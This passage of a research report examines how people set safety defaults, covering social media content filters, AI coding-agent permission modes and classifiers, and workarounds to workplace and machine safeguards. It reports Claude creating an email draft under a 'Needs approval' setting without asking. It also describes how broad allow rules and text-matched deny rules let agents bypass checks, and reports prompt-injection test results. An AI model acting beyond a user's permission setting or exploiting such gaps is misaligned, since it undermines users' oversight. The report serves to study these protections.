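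People were much more likely to keep protections against unwanted contact. Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) describes a trial with 3,201 adults and 5,717 teenagers. The protections stopped strangers from messaging participants, kept their locations private and limited suggestions of new contacts. About three-quarters of participants looked at these settings when prompted, and 92 per cent of those who looked left every protection on. Adults and teenagers did so at the same rate.

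The simulated platform had no messaging, so participants had little to gain from turning the protections off. Those who turned one off understood the settings better than those who left them alone. Among adults, 76 per cent of those who changed a setting answered correctly about what the settings did, compared with 64 per cent of the others. Lack of understanding therefore does not seem to explain why people weakened their protection, though it may help explain why some kept it.

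Optional protections for teenagers have reached far fewer people. SBS reports that jurors in a 2026 trial saw internal Meta documents showing that 1.8 per cent had adopted Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling. Instagram's design director testified that the company knew fewer people would use the feature if it wasn't the default, according to The Jerusalem Post. Meta later turned the reminder on by default for teenagers.

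Parents don't often use monitoring tools either. According to earlier figures reported by The Hill, parents used Snapchat's own tools to monitor less than 1 per cent of its under-age users. At the 2026 trial, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed how many teenage accounts had parental controls turned on. Without that number, it is hard to know how often parents are involved in choosing a teenager's filter.

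### Whether a stricter level prevents harm

Most of the available evidence concerns what people see rather than what happens to them afterwards. Meta hired the online safety company Alice to compare Instagram's teenage settings with those of a leading competitor. Teenagers on the default 13+ setting saw 68 per cent less mature content than on the competitor's service, and those on Limited Content saw 96 per cent less. Switching from 13+ to Limited Content would therefore remove about seven-eighths of the remaining mature content.

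The stricter setting also prevents teenagers from reading or posting comments, so parents have to weigh that loss against the protection. A report covered by TIME found that harmful content and unwanted messages still reached Instagram's Teen Accounts. Meta replied that hundreds of millions of teenagers were seeing less sensitive content and getting less unwanted contact.

A study by Meta and the University of Chicago found that parental supervision and controls, such as time limits, had little impact on children's social media use, according to The American Bazaar's coverage of another trial. But a filter could reduce a child's distress without reducing their time online, so this finding does not show whether filters help.

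None of these studies links people's choice of filter level with later harm, such as distress, self-harm or abuse. Comparing people on strict and loose settings would not show whether filters reduce harm, because people who have already had a bad experience may choose a stricter filter, which would make the filter look harmful.

A platform could get a better answer by randomly preselecting different options for new users. Suppose that 9 per cent of those who started with all content were later upset by something they saw, compared with 8 per cent of those who started with reduced content. If the preselected option affected the settings of only 27 per cent of users, as Ofcom's figures suggest, the difference of one percentage point must come from that group, so reduced content would have prevented distress for nearly 4 per cent of them. The experiment would not measure how reduced content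 affects the 58 per cent who would choose to see everything whichever option was preselected.

### Filtering one's own feed

The argument for letting people choose their own filter settings is strongest when adults filter what they themselves see. A filter's mistakes then mostly affect the user, who either sees something upsetting or misses something they wanted. Users also know things a platform doesn't, such as whether they are recovering from an eating disorder or have to follow violent news for work.

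Ofcom's *Summary of each section* (2026) proposes new options that would let adults on some of the most widely used services in Britain avoid, or get a warning about, content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and content that is abusive or incites hatred. Someone who finds one kind of content distressing could hide it and still see the rest. Users would decide whether to use the filters.

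A personal filter can affect other users, because hiding a post does not remove it for anyone else. Ofcom's *User empowerment and content control tools* (2025) describes a trial in which people given a simpler "Hide Post" button hid more posts but blocked and reported less. The platform may therefore have received fewer warnings about content that could harm others. Follow-up prompts and feedback more than made up for this drop.

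Jhaver and Zhang (2023) asked 984 US adults whether they would rather have platforms regulate hate speech, sexual content and violence for everyone or control them through their own settings. The more harm people thought such content did to others, the less likely they were to prefer personal settings. This concern about others is reasonable for hate speech, because hiding a threat from your own feed does not protect the person it targets.

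### Choosing for a child or a customer

A parent who sets a filter for a child, or a developer who sets one for an app's users, may know a lot about those people but doesn't experience the result directly. The case for letting the parent or developer choose then depends on how well their interests match those of the child or users.

Instagram's 13+ setting is an example from 2025 and 2026. A single setting for all teenagers can't reflect a parent's knowledge that one 15-year-old is ready for "More Content" and another needs "Limited Content". Most parents also want to protect their child from harm. But a parent may not know what the teenager sees online or notice when a filter blocks useful information.

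In Ofcom's 2026 survey, support for locking protective settings on for under-18s was lower among 16- and 17-year-olds (64 per cent) than among 13- to 15-year-olds (72 per cent) or adults (79 per cent). The question covered contact and location settings, not content filters.

A developer's interests may differ more from those of the people affected. A company loses customers when its filter blocks harmless requests, but when it misses harmful content, much of the harm may fall on a single user. Some developers still have a good reason to let abusive text through, such as the maker of a tool for human moderators that has to analyse it. Microsoft's approval process could allow that use without removing the minimum level of filtering for every app. But a newcomer with an equally good reason cannot apply while Microsoft is not accepting new managed customers.

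The UK government plans to prevent under-18s from using AI chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, according to an open letter from Ofcom (2026). Adults could still choose explicit fiction for themselves.

### Loosening what a model produces about other people

The argument for letting users choose is weakest when they loosen a filter to produce something that could harm someone else. xAI launched its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, in August 2025 with a "spicy" mode for sexual content. Journalists soon found that it would make sexualised videos of real celebrities.

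When the filter fails to block such a video, the person shown in it is harmed. The user who chose the filter's mode loses nothing, however well informed they are. Users' knowledge of their own tastes doesn't help them set the right level either, because what matters is whether the person in the video agreed to it. A user may have that person's consent, but the filter usually can't check.

Google's fixed filters for Google Cloud customers give third parties some protection, for example by blocking sensitive personal information. But customers can adjust the harassment filter, even though Google defines harassment as threatening or abusive comments aimed at another person.

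One argument for leaving that filter adjustable is that the same words can be an insult in a novel or a threat to a classmate. In one of Google's examples, a developer asks Gemini for disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The classifier rated the reply as medium for both probability and severity of harassment, and the strictest level blocked it, though it would have hurt nobody. Someone writing a comedy app could reasonably switch to "block few", which would have let the reply through. But that setting would also allow a medium-rated message about a real person. A separate minimum level of filtering for content about identifiable people would protect them without blocking the joke, if the system could reliably tell the two apart.

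### Whether adults' filters should start on or off

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services covered by Ofcom's proposals to offer adults control over what they see, but it doesn't specify whether the filters should start on or off. A service must seek to let every registered adult keep or change the default at the earliest possible opportunity. Ofcom would not require services to provide the new filters if their terms ban all the relevant content.

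*Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023) describes critics and scholars who want individual users, rather than centralised platforms, to make moderation decisions. In Jhaver and Zhang's survey, people who strongly supported free speech were more likely to prefer personal settings. Their analysis suggests that users see these tools as a way to control their own feeds rather than as a limit on other people's speech. A filter that is on by default fits this view less well, because the company has made the first decision.

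People who put protection first want safety settings to be on by default. OneID, which sells identity checks and so has a financial interest, told Ofcom that the internet should be "child safe" by default, with adults proving their age to see adult content, including content that is harmful but legal. Ofcom's guidance on the safety of women and girls recommends certain protective defaults for everyone, to make groups at greater risk safer. In Ofcom's 2026 survey, 72 per cent of adults supported turning on contact and location protections for all users.

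Defaults affect what people choose even when everyone is asked to make a choice. In Ofcom's sign-up trial, everyone saw the choice before reaching the feed, but the share who chose reduced content ranged from 15 to 42 per cent depending on which option was preselected. A company could therefore give every adult the opportunity the Act requires and still strongly influence the result.

For every 1,000 adults, changing the preselected option would move about 270 from the full feed to the reduced one. People whose harmless posts the classifier flags would lose those readers, none of whom had objected to the posts. But under the current default, some of the 270 might see posts encouraging self-harm because they never changed a setting. Since these people accept either default, their choices are not evidence of which is better. That depends on how much harm the filter prevents and how much harmless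 content it hides.

A default that covers a post with a warning would reduce the conflict. The writer would keep any reader willing to tap through, and people avoiding the subject would not see it unexpectedly. Ofcom's draft allows services to offer such warnings or blurring, but users could still reveal the post with one tap, so this would protect them less than hiding it.

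## How people set the permissions of AI agents

Permission settings limit what an AI agent can do, unlike content filters, which limit what an AI model writes. A coding agent can delete files, publish code or send data to another company, and its user cannot always undo these actions.

### From asking every time to never asking

When a developer uses Claude Code in Manual mode and the agent tries to run a project's tests, the approval prompt shows the command and up to four answers, according to Anthropic's documentation. The developer can approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts for commands that begin the same way, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse.

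The second answer creates an allow rule, a standing permission for one kind of command. Claude Code saves the rule in a settings file and applies it to every later session in that project, but permission to edit files expires when the session ends. Users can also write ask rules, which always produce a prompt, and deny rules, which always block. If several rules cover the same command, deny rules take precedence over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules.

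In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, does most of the reviewing. The agent can still read files and edit those in the project without review, because the user can check the edits afterwards. The classifier is given the user's requests and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong one cannot sway the decision.

Anthropic also chose how strict the classifier is. In the company's tests, a fast first stage blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reviews only the actions the first stage flagged. It removes most of the false alarms but misses more dangerous actions, so the final rates are the 0.4 per cent of harmless actions blocked and 17 per cent of dangerous ones missed mentioned earlier. Users adjust the classifier by writing rules in plain English about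 what to block or allow, not by changing its strictness directly.

Other coding agents offer a similar range.

| | Claude Code | OpenAI's Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves actions | Manual mode | Default mode | Allowlist |
| An AI model reviews actions | Auto mode | Auto-review | Auto-review |
| Few or no checks | Bypass mode | Full Access | Run Everything |

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area where commands can change only certain files and normally cannot reach the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the default mode asks the user only about actions that would go outside the sandbox. OpenAI's guide to the auto-review feature, *Auto-review*, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it changes who reviews these actions but not the limits of the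 sandbox.

Cursor also uses a sandbox where it can and sends riskier actions to a classifier. Its announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, warns that the classifier is sometimes too permissive and sometimes too cautious, and advises people who want strict control to use Allowlist and approve actions themselves.

### When an allow rule amounts to no check

A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" permits almost everything, unlike a narrow rule that allows only the command for viewing a project's history. A Python program can delete files, upload passwords or start other programs. It can also get around a rule that denies the usual delete command, because Claude Code checks such rules against the text of the command, not what the command does.

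Many users have rules this broad. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed every command for Python or a similar tool. Anthropic does not make clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. About 48 per cent of all users had a rule that left little protection in the first case, and about 24 per cent in the second. The share of users with allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

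The security company UpGuard (2026) counted the rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers published on GitHub.

| Content of the settings file | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Allows the delete command with any target | 22.2% |
| Allows downloads from and uploads to any address | 21.3% |
| Allows publishing code changes | 19.7% |
| Allows any Python command | 14.5% |
| Allows any command for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs | 14.4% |
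| Contains at least one deny rule | 1.1% |

Developers normally keep these files private, so those who published them may be less careful or less experienced than most. UpGuard also counted one file per project, while Anthropic counted people. Someone with a broad rule in one of ten projects would raise Anthropic's figure more than UpGuard's, which may help explain why Anthropic's is higher.

The low share of files with deny rules probably makes users look more lax than they are. Claude Code adds an allow rule to this kind of file when a user answers "don't ask again", but a user has to write a deny rule deliberately, and may put it in another settings file that covers all projects.

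Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users within OpenAI allowed all commands beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that started a second copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

Manufacturers can make a broad rule less dangerous without removing it. UpGuard found that 29 per cent of files allowed any use of "find", a search command that can also delete files or run other programs. In the current version of Claude Code, Manual mode asks before "find" does either, even if the user has allowed the command. Auto mode suspends rules that allow any Python command or any shell command until the user leaves that mode.

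### What an organisation can fix

An employer can set minimum protections for some of these choices through managed settings, which administrators distribute and employees cannot override. These settings can remove bypass mode or auto mode from the menu, or set the mode in which sessions start. An employee can still switch out of the starting mode unless the administrator has disabled the alternatives.

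Managed deny rules apply in every mode, including bypass. But they match the text of a command, so a rule that blocks the usual command for publishing code won't block a different command that does the same thing. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for file and network limits that must hold however the agent writes the command.

In auto mode, administrators can also add instructions for the classifier, including blocks on certain actions. Anthropic divides these blocks into soft ones, which an employee's own allow entry can override, and hard ones, which it can't. A company that writes "never deploy to production" as a soft block might not realize that employees can override it.

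### Which blocks remain in auto mode

The user can lift a soft block on an action by specifically asking for that action. This does not weaken protection against other actions. If the user writes "force-push this branch", the classifier lets the agent overwrite the shared history of that branch. A general request such as "clean up the repo" does not permit this.

The built-in hard block covers sending code or secrets outside the user's trusted systems. Users cannot lift it by asking the agent for the action, but they can run the command by hand or leave auto mode. In the terminal, pressing Shift+Tab once returns the session to Manual mode, where the user can approve the action at an ordinary prompt. Users can also replace the built-in list of hard blocks with another list, unless an administrator has supplied the rules. Someone working alone can therefore change or bypass even a hard block.

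Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, as dangerous. Involving the user at that point is sensible, provided they read the approval prompt.

### What users do as they gain experience

People give Claude Code more freedom the longer they use it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The study predates auto mode, so these users had no classifier to review the agent's actions in their place.

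Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. They may instead have got used to the agent and become lax.

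Turning off approval prompts would by itself lead to some increase in interruptions, because users can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action. But for this to explain the whole rise from 5 to 9 per cent of turns, users would have to interrupt about 21 per cent of turns in sessions without approvals and only 1 per cent in the others, which seems unlikely. Some of the rise may also come from users paying closer attention, or from harder tasks, which Anthropic mentions as another possible cause.

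More interruptions do not necessarily mean better protection. People most often interrupted the agent to correct it or give it missing technical information, which accounted for 32 per cent of cases. In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People seem to interrupt mainly to improve the work, and an interruption may come too late to prevent a deletion that takes less than a second.

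The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared in its data in February 2026, so those with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have disliked approval prompts from their first week. To measure the effect of experience, researchers would have to follow the same people over time.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some evidence that people who delegate more to agents have the skill to justify it. In about 400,000 sessions, a typical prompt from an expert led the agent to take 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices achieved what they wanted, with evidence such as passing tests, in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with at least intermediate knowledge, after adjusting for the type and value of the task. Expertise here means knowledge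 of the task, not experience with the agent, and the study did not measure whether experts avoided dangerous actions.

Users also look closely at some decisions. Anthropic reports that they approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Rejecting a plan often means asking for changes, so it does not necessarily mean that the user spotted a danger. Users may be focusing on the decisions where they can contribute most.

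The 97 per cent figure fits either reading because, as with the Windows prompts, most requests may be harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which does not get tired, approves 99.1 per cent of the requests it sees. Researchers can infer habituation from an approval rate only if they also know how many of the requests were dangerous, as they did in the experiment with 1,053 testers.

Standing rules are harder to explain as more selective supervision. A user who had learned which actions need watching would keep the prompts for those and allow the rest. A rule that allows all Python commands removes the prompts for safe and risky commands alike. Users may set these rules partly because the product offers "don't ask again" just when they want to get on with the work.

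Anthropic reports that users started 25 per cent of interactive sessions in bypass mode. This mode may be suitable on an isolated machine, but the company does not say how many of these sessions ran on one. If most ran on ordinary computers with valuable files, the figure would be the clearest sign in the usage records that users are lax about safety.

### Whether manually approved sessions were more dangerous

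Anthropic argues for auto mode by comparing it with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions for review, and the account owners had all agreed to let the company analyse their data. An AI model rated how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

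These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 24 in each contained serious unrequested harm. If the system flagged 381 sessions in Manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent even though the modes were equally safe. If it instead flagged fewer sessions in auto mode than in Manual mode, the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic does not report the number of sessions or the share flagged in each mode.

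Users had also chosen their own mode, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Auto mode was not yet the default, and Anthropic advised people to review sensitive work themselves. If they followed that advice, manual sessions would more often have involved live databases, where a mistake does more damage, and manual review would look worse than it is. But people may have used auto mode for longer tasks, which would give the agent more chances to do harm in each session and make auto mode look worse.

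The comparison's definition of harm may also favour auto mode. It counts harmful actions that the user did not explicitly ask for, and auto mode's classifier blocks many risky actions unless the user has specifically asked for them. In Manual mode, a user can knowingly approve an action they had not requested when prompted, but the comparison may still count it as unrequested harm.

The result is still some evidence against relying on manual approval as people practise it, because the gap was large and appeared at every level of severity. But some of the manual sessions probably included broad allow rules, so the result does not show how auto mode would compare with a person who read every prompt. In its earlier account, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

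The agent's underlying model mattered more than the mode when attackers hid instructions in outside material such as web pages. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested whether such instructions could make an agent harm its user. Against three recent Claude models, none of the attacks succeeded in auto mode and 0.09 per cent succeeded in bypass mode. Against an OpenAI model running in Codex, 19 per cent succeeded with Full Access and about 6 per cent with Auto-review, so the automatic check made a much larger difference there. The software developer Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation of the Claude results and suggested that hidden instructions to install a malicious package might still work.

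### Whether auto mode makes people more productive

Anthropic reports that, among business customers who have adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) than people who don't. This is another comparison between people who chose different settings. Busy developers have the most to gain from fewer prompts, so those who switched may already have been submitting more changes. The figure could instead understate the benefit if auto mode users take on larger tasks, because each of their pull requests may then contain more work.

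Fewer interruptions save time. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from work inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval to leave the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, so the user had to answer only three times. Answering all 720 would have taken more than three hours at 16 seconds each, the median time for an ordinary prompt in one of the experiments described earlier. The agent would also have had to wait whenever the user was away.

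OpenAI's staff now use Auto-review for most of the text that Codex processes in its desktop app. The share of staff who have chosen it could be smaller, because an agent that works for hours uninterrupted processes far more text than one that keeps stopping.

### A new default

Auto mode was optional at first, but on 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on individual and small-team plans. In October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans. Large organisations had longer to prepare, but the current version of Claude Code also starts their terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode, unless a user or administrator has chosen otherwise.

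Under the new default, users who had never changed the settings and read each prompt carefully have lost protection unless they switch back, because they now rely on a classifier that misses some dangers. Users who approved prompts without reading them have probably gained protection. So have users with a rule allowing all Python commands, because auto mode suspends the rule and sends those commands to the classifier.

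People who had already made bypass mode their default have the most to gain from auto mode, but they may not switch to it. Claude Code offers them the switch once, and if they decline, bypass mode remains their default.

Auto mode may attract some of them anyway, since it removes most prompts but keeps some checks. The robotics company Nuro wanted such an option before it existed. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Nuro's engineers hated approving actions one by one, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip permissions altogether. One engineer started building a system that would approve routine actions, about 90 per cent of the total, and send sensitive ones to a person.

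Whether the new default reduces harm overall depends on how many people are in each group. Anthropic has not published a test that assigned new users to the two modes at random.

### Actual and apparent control

Michael and Roesner argue in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) that commercial agents reduce users' actual control over permissions while appearing to give them control. They tested five products in May and June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, Codex, and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. The products tended either to ask the user for permission very often or to leave the decision to an AI model that the user could barely influence.

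One example is the Claude chatbot, where users could set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Even with "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. The software had marked the action as not requiring approval, and Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool completely.

The label "Needs approval" was misleading, because the agent could create a requested draft without asking for approval. Users who wanted to approve every action had no setting that would let them, and a researcher who counted people on this setting would overestimate how many actions they reviewed. Creating a draft that the user has just asked for may be harmless, though, and many people would not want a prompt for it.

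Michael and Roesner also found that users had less control than they might expect. After giving a Claude Cowork session access to a folder, users could not revoke that access within the app, and it remained in force when they reopened the session. ChatGPT's agent mode used a remote browser for which users could not set any permissions, and it opened Gmail without the approval that the ordinary chatbot required.

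The objection applies less strongly to Claude Code's auto mode. Michael and Roesner did not test this mode, and they note that users can turn it on and off freely. Users can also see which mode they are in, require a permission prompt for particular commands, and read the classifier's rules. But they cannot predict every decision, because the classifier interprets those rules and may treat similar actions differently.

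Manual approval can also give only the appearance of control. A person who approves a dangerous command without reading it has formally made the decision but has missed the chance to prevent harm. Yan's experiment with standing rules showed that feeling in control is not a reliable guide either.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems that researchers had proposed or built. Twelve tried to reduce the work of setting permissions, and twelve enforced their rules by predictable means instead of relying on an AI model's judgement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, while most of the commercial products did. Someone who gives an agent broad access for one task needs to be able to withdraw it afterwards.

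A product can also change a user's setting without the user noticing. In *Run mode not respected*, a complaint on Cursor's forum, a user who had chosen Allowlist objected to an approval prompt with the box "Enable Auto-review" already ticked. If the user approved the command without unticking the box, Cursor switched to Auto-review for all later work. A reply acknowledged that the prompt did not make consent clear enough, and said that Cursor would remember the choice of anyone who unticked the box. Until then, Cursor's usage records would have counted a user who overlooked the box as having chosen Auto-review.

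## Surveys and interviews: the reasons people give for weakening protection

In surveys and interviews, the most common reason people give for weakening a protection is that it slows work down. People may give this reason too readily because it sounds better than carelessness, but researchers can sometimes check whether it is true.

### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. They found that people weigh the effort a rule takes against what they and the company gain from it. The compliance budget is the limited amount of time and effort an employee will spend on security. If every rule draws on the same budget, a new rule can lead people to stop following an old one, even if each takes only a minute. A company could miss this effect if it tests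 one warning at a time.

Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, looked for the same pattern in 126 interviews and 1,256 survey responses from a major energy company. In one survey scenario, a group has to share a large number of files before a deadline, but some members lack access, and arranging it takes about a week. Employees ranked four workarounds by how likely they were to use them and rated how serious a breach of policy each one was. The most popular choice, at 32.6 per cent, was to email the restricted files to the group's whole mailing list. The people who chose it rated its severity at 4 out of 5.

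These employees knew they were taking a risk. Most commented that missing the deadline would certainly cause severe harm, while a breach was only a possibility. Much of the damage from a breach would also fall on the company, not on them. Giving people access within an hour instead of a week would probably help more than explaining the risk again.

All four options involved breaking the rules, so the survey cannot show how many employees would have waited for access. Even if employees had answered at random, each option would have come first 25 per cent of the time.

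In the interviews, half of the employees said they shared passwords when a colleague lacked access. Some 53 per cent had put sensitive data on their own unencrypted USB drives because the company's encrypted drives were slower to use. People give such explanations after the fact, and someone who says "I had to get the job done" may have acted out of habit. But some complaints were about matters of fact, such as encrypted drives too small for the files. If such a complaint is accurate, the employee had a real reason, even if other things also influenced the choice.

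Kirlappos and colleagues also noticed that many of the answers rested on a weaker argument, that people had broken the rule many times and nothing bad had happened. When breaches are rare, that experience is poor evidence about the risk.

### Machine guards that get in the way

German accident insurers have asked how often people weaken a protection as well as why. In 2004 they surveyed 940 people about machine guards in metalworking. About two-thirds of the respondents were inspectors or safety engineers. Many guards have a switch that stops the machine when someone opens them, and workers can defeat the guard by bridging or removing the switch. The questionnaire began, "In your opinion, what percentage of safeguards on machines are permanently defeated?" It is reproduced in a report on the website of DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body.

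Respondents in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) estimated that, on average, 14 per cent of protective devices were bypassed permanently and 23 per cent temporarily. Companies' safety engineers estimated the total at 32 per cent, and the insurers' inspectors estimated it at 38 per cent.

Another question asked respondents for their explanation of why people defeat guards. They gave 1,605 reasons, which fall into four groups.

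| Reason | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Saving time, raising output or coping with time pressure | 43% |
| Convenience, easier work or a guard badly suited to the task | 43% |
| Ignoring, underestimating or not knowing the danger | 11% |
| Organisational obstacles and other reasons | 2% |

Most of these respondents were explaining other people's behaviour. The insurers therefore also studied 202 defeated guards that inspectors had found, using a second questionnaire that included questions for the machine's operator. DGUV reports that when operators were asked how they benefited from defeating the guard, about a quarter mentioned faster work or higher output. Others wanted to see what the machine was doing, and 9 per cent said the job required defeating the guard.

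The design of the machines often supported the operators' reasons for defeating guards. Among machines whose guards had been defeated for automatic running or for setting up, 30 to 40 per cent offered no safe way to do that job with the guard working. Simply making the guards on those machines impossible to defeat would have stopped the work.

But people who had a good reason to defeat a guard for one task often left it defeated for others. In more than two-thirds of cases where someone had defeated a guard for a particular task, nobody restored it for normal running, although doing so would usually have been quick. Five per cent of operators did not know that the guard on their machine was defeated. A guard that switched back on automatically after each special task would have helped both these operators and those who left guards defeated.

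DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a newer survey in which 839 people, most of them safety professionals, estimated the share of machines with defeated guards in the companies they supervised. The average was 27 per cent across all industries and 40 per cent in wood and metalworking. The earlier estimate of 37 per cent was for guards in metalworking, not machines. Since one machine can have several guards, comparing the estimates doesn't show whether the practice has become more common.

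Respondents most often named fault clearing (63 per cent), setting up (52 per cent) and repair (51 per cent) as the tasks for which people defeat guards. During all three tasks, the operator may need to watch the machine move or make small adjustments. British research described in *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* also identified poor machine design as a major cause.

Managers often tolerate defeated guards. Half of the respondents said that a superior had known about a defeated guard. In companies where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines had defeated guards, compared with 23 per cent elsewhere. Tolerance may encourage the practice, but managers also have more chances to find out about defeated guards where there are more of them.

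### Time pressure, trust and AI agents

Software developers give similar reasons for not checking what their AI agents ask to do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then surveyed 115 others. The 107 who had noticed permission requests, or weren't sure whether they had, answered the questions about them. Respondents mostly picked from lists of statements the researchers had drawn from the interviews.

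The most vivid accounts of time pressure came from the interviews. One developer, describing a job due in three hours, said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. The survey has no separate figure for time pressure, but 42 per cent said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

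Developers sensibly paid more attention when more was at stake. About 70 per cent watched an agent more closely when the task was important or risky, and 77 per cent took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Trust, by contrast, made many people less cautious. About 57 per cent were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its maker, and 32 per cent watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. This is reasonable if the agent is safer, but a short run of good behaviour is weak evidence that it is.

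Thirty-four per cent of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher, because people tend not to report their own carelessness. They also warn product designers against treating repeated approvals as a preference. If a user approved requests because they were tired, a system that learned from those approvals would then allow similar requests automatically.

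The answers also varied considerably with the wording of the question. About 70 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully. At least 24 of the 107 respondents therefore said they paid close attention but did not say they read the requests carefully. The respondents were unpaid volunteers, recruited partly through online forums about software and AI agents, and may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most users.

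### Thinking one needs less protection

The clearest sign of misjudged danger comes from the 202 defeated guards. Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.53 on average and inspectors at 4.23, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Nearly a third of operators said they needed no guard on the machine. Lüken and colleagues conclude that operators significantly underestimate the danger.

However, some of the answers attributed to operators may be other people's estimates. Inspectors or company staff filled in only about 31 per cent of the forms on site, and the instructions told them to estimate the operator's answers if they could not ask. Part of the gap may therefore reflect what inspectors thought of operators. The researchers also did not question operators who had left their guards in place. If those operators would have rated the danger just as low, misjudgement would not explain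 why only some operators defeat guards.

In answer to another question, about 29 per cent of operators said they gladly accepted the greater risk and were brave. Someone who knowingly accepts a risk has different preferences from the inspector but is not necessarily mistaken about the danger, so training about it might not change what that person does.

Of the 115 agent users, 73 per cent said they fully understood how their agent behaved, but 63 per cent said they sometimes doubted that it was doing what it claimed. At least 41 people must have given both answers, which suggests that many were too sure of their understanding. Salerno and colleagues report only the total for each answer, so it is unclear whether the confident users approved more requests.

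For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and watched 14 of them do a coding task with an AI agent. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first instructions, although several had just described security risks in detail. This shows how far people's accounts of their own caution can differ from what they do. Only two noticed a security problem that the task had not pointed out, and one of them was among the less experienced. Experience did not predict who noticed a problem, but with only two successes, the study could have missed a real effect.

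People may also accept that a danger is real but expect it to affect others. Day, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder perspectives on the adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance*, interviewed 60 people in British road safety, policing, insurance, car manufacturing and related fields. One policy specialist summed up drivers' reaction to safety campaigns as "it might happen to somebody else, it's not going to happen to me". This is a professional's impression of drivers and does not measure what drivers believe.

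### What drivers say they would accept

Some people want less protection because they enjoy what it prevents. Day and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of British drivers, most of whom had never used speed assistance. Concern that the system might be unsafe and a wish to drive faster and enjoy driving separately predicted an intention to override it. More accurate speed-limit data might reassure drivers worried about safety, but it would give those who want to drive faster no reason to keep the system on.

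In *ISA in the USA?*, Reagan and Cicchino (2025) asked 1,802 US drivers whether they would find speed assistance acceptable and keep it turned on. Each driver was asked about one version: a warning, an accelerator pedal that resists speeding, or a speed limiter. Over 60 per cent of those asked about the warning agreed, compared with about 50 per cent for each of the other two. The gap shrank once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. About three-quarters of all respondents thought the technology would reduce speeding-related crashes, so many must have believed that it worked but not wanted the stronger versions themselves.

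Only a quarter to a third of drivers would accept a system that stepped in at 1 to 2 mph over the speed limit, but a majority would accept one that stepped in at 10 mph over.

A manufacturer choosing a single setting therefore has to weigh how much it protects each user against how many people will keep it. The setting that more people keep may not prevent more injuries. The field trial estimates given earlier suggest that a warning in every car would cut serious injuries by 3 per cent and an overridable limiter by 12 per cent. If 60 per cent of drivers kept the warning and 50 per cent kept the limiter, and those drivers were typical, the reductions would be about 1.8 and 6 per cent. At 60 per cent use, the warning would prevent more serious injuries than the limiter only if fewer than 15 per cent of drivers kept the limiter.

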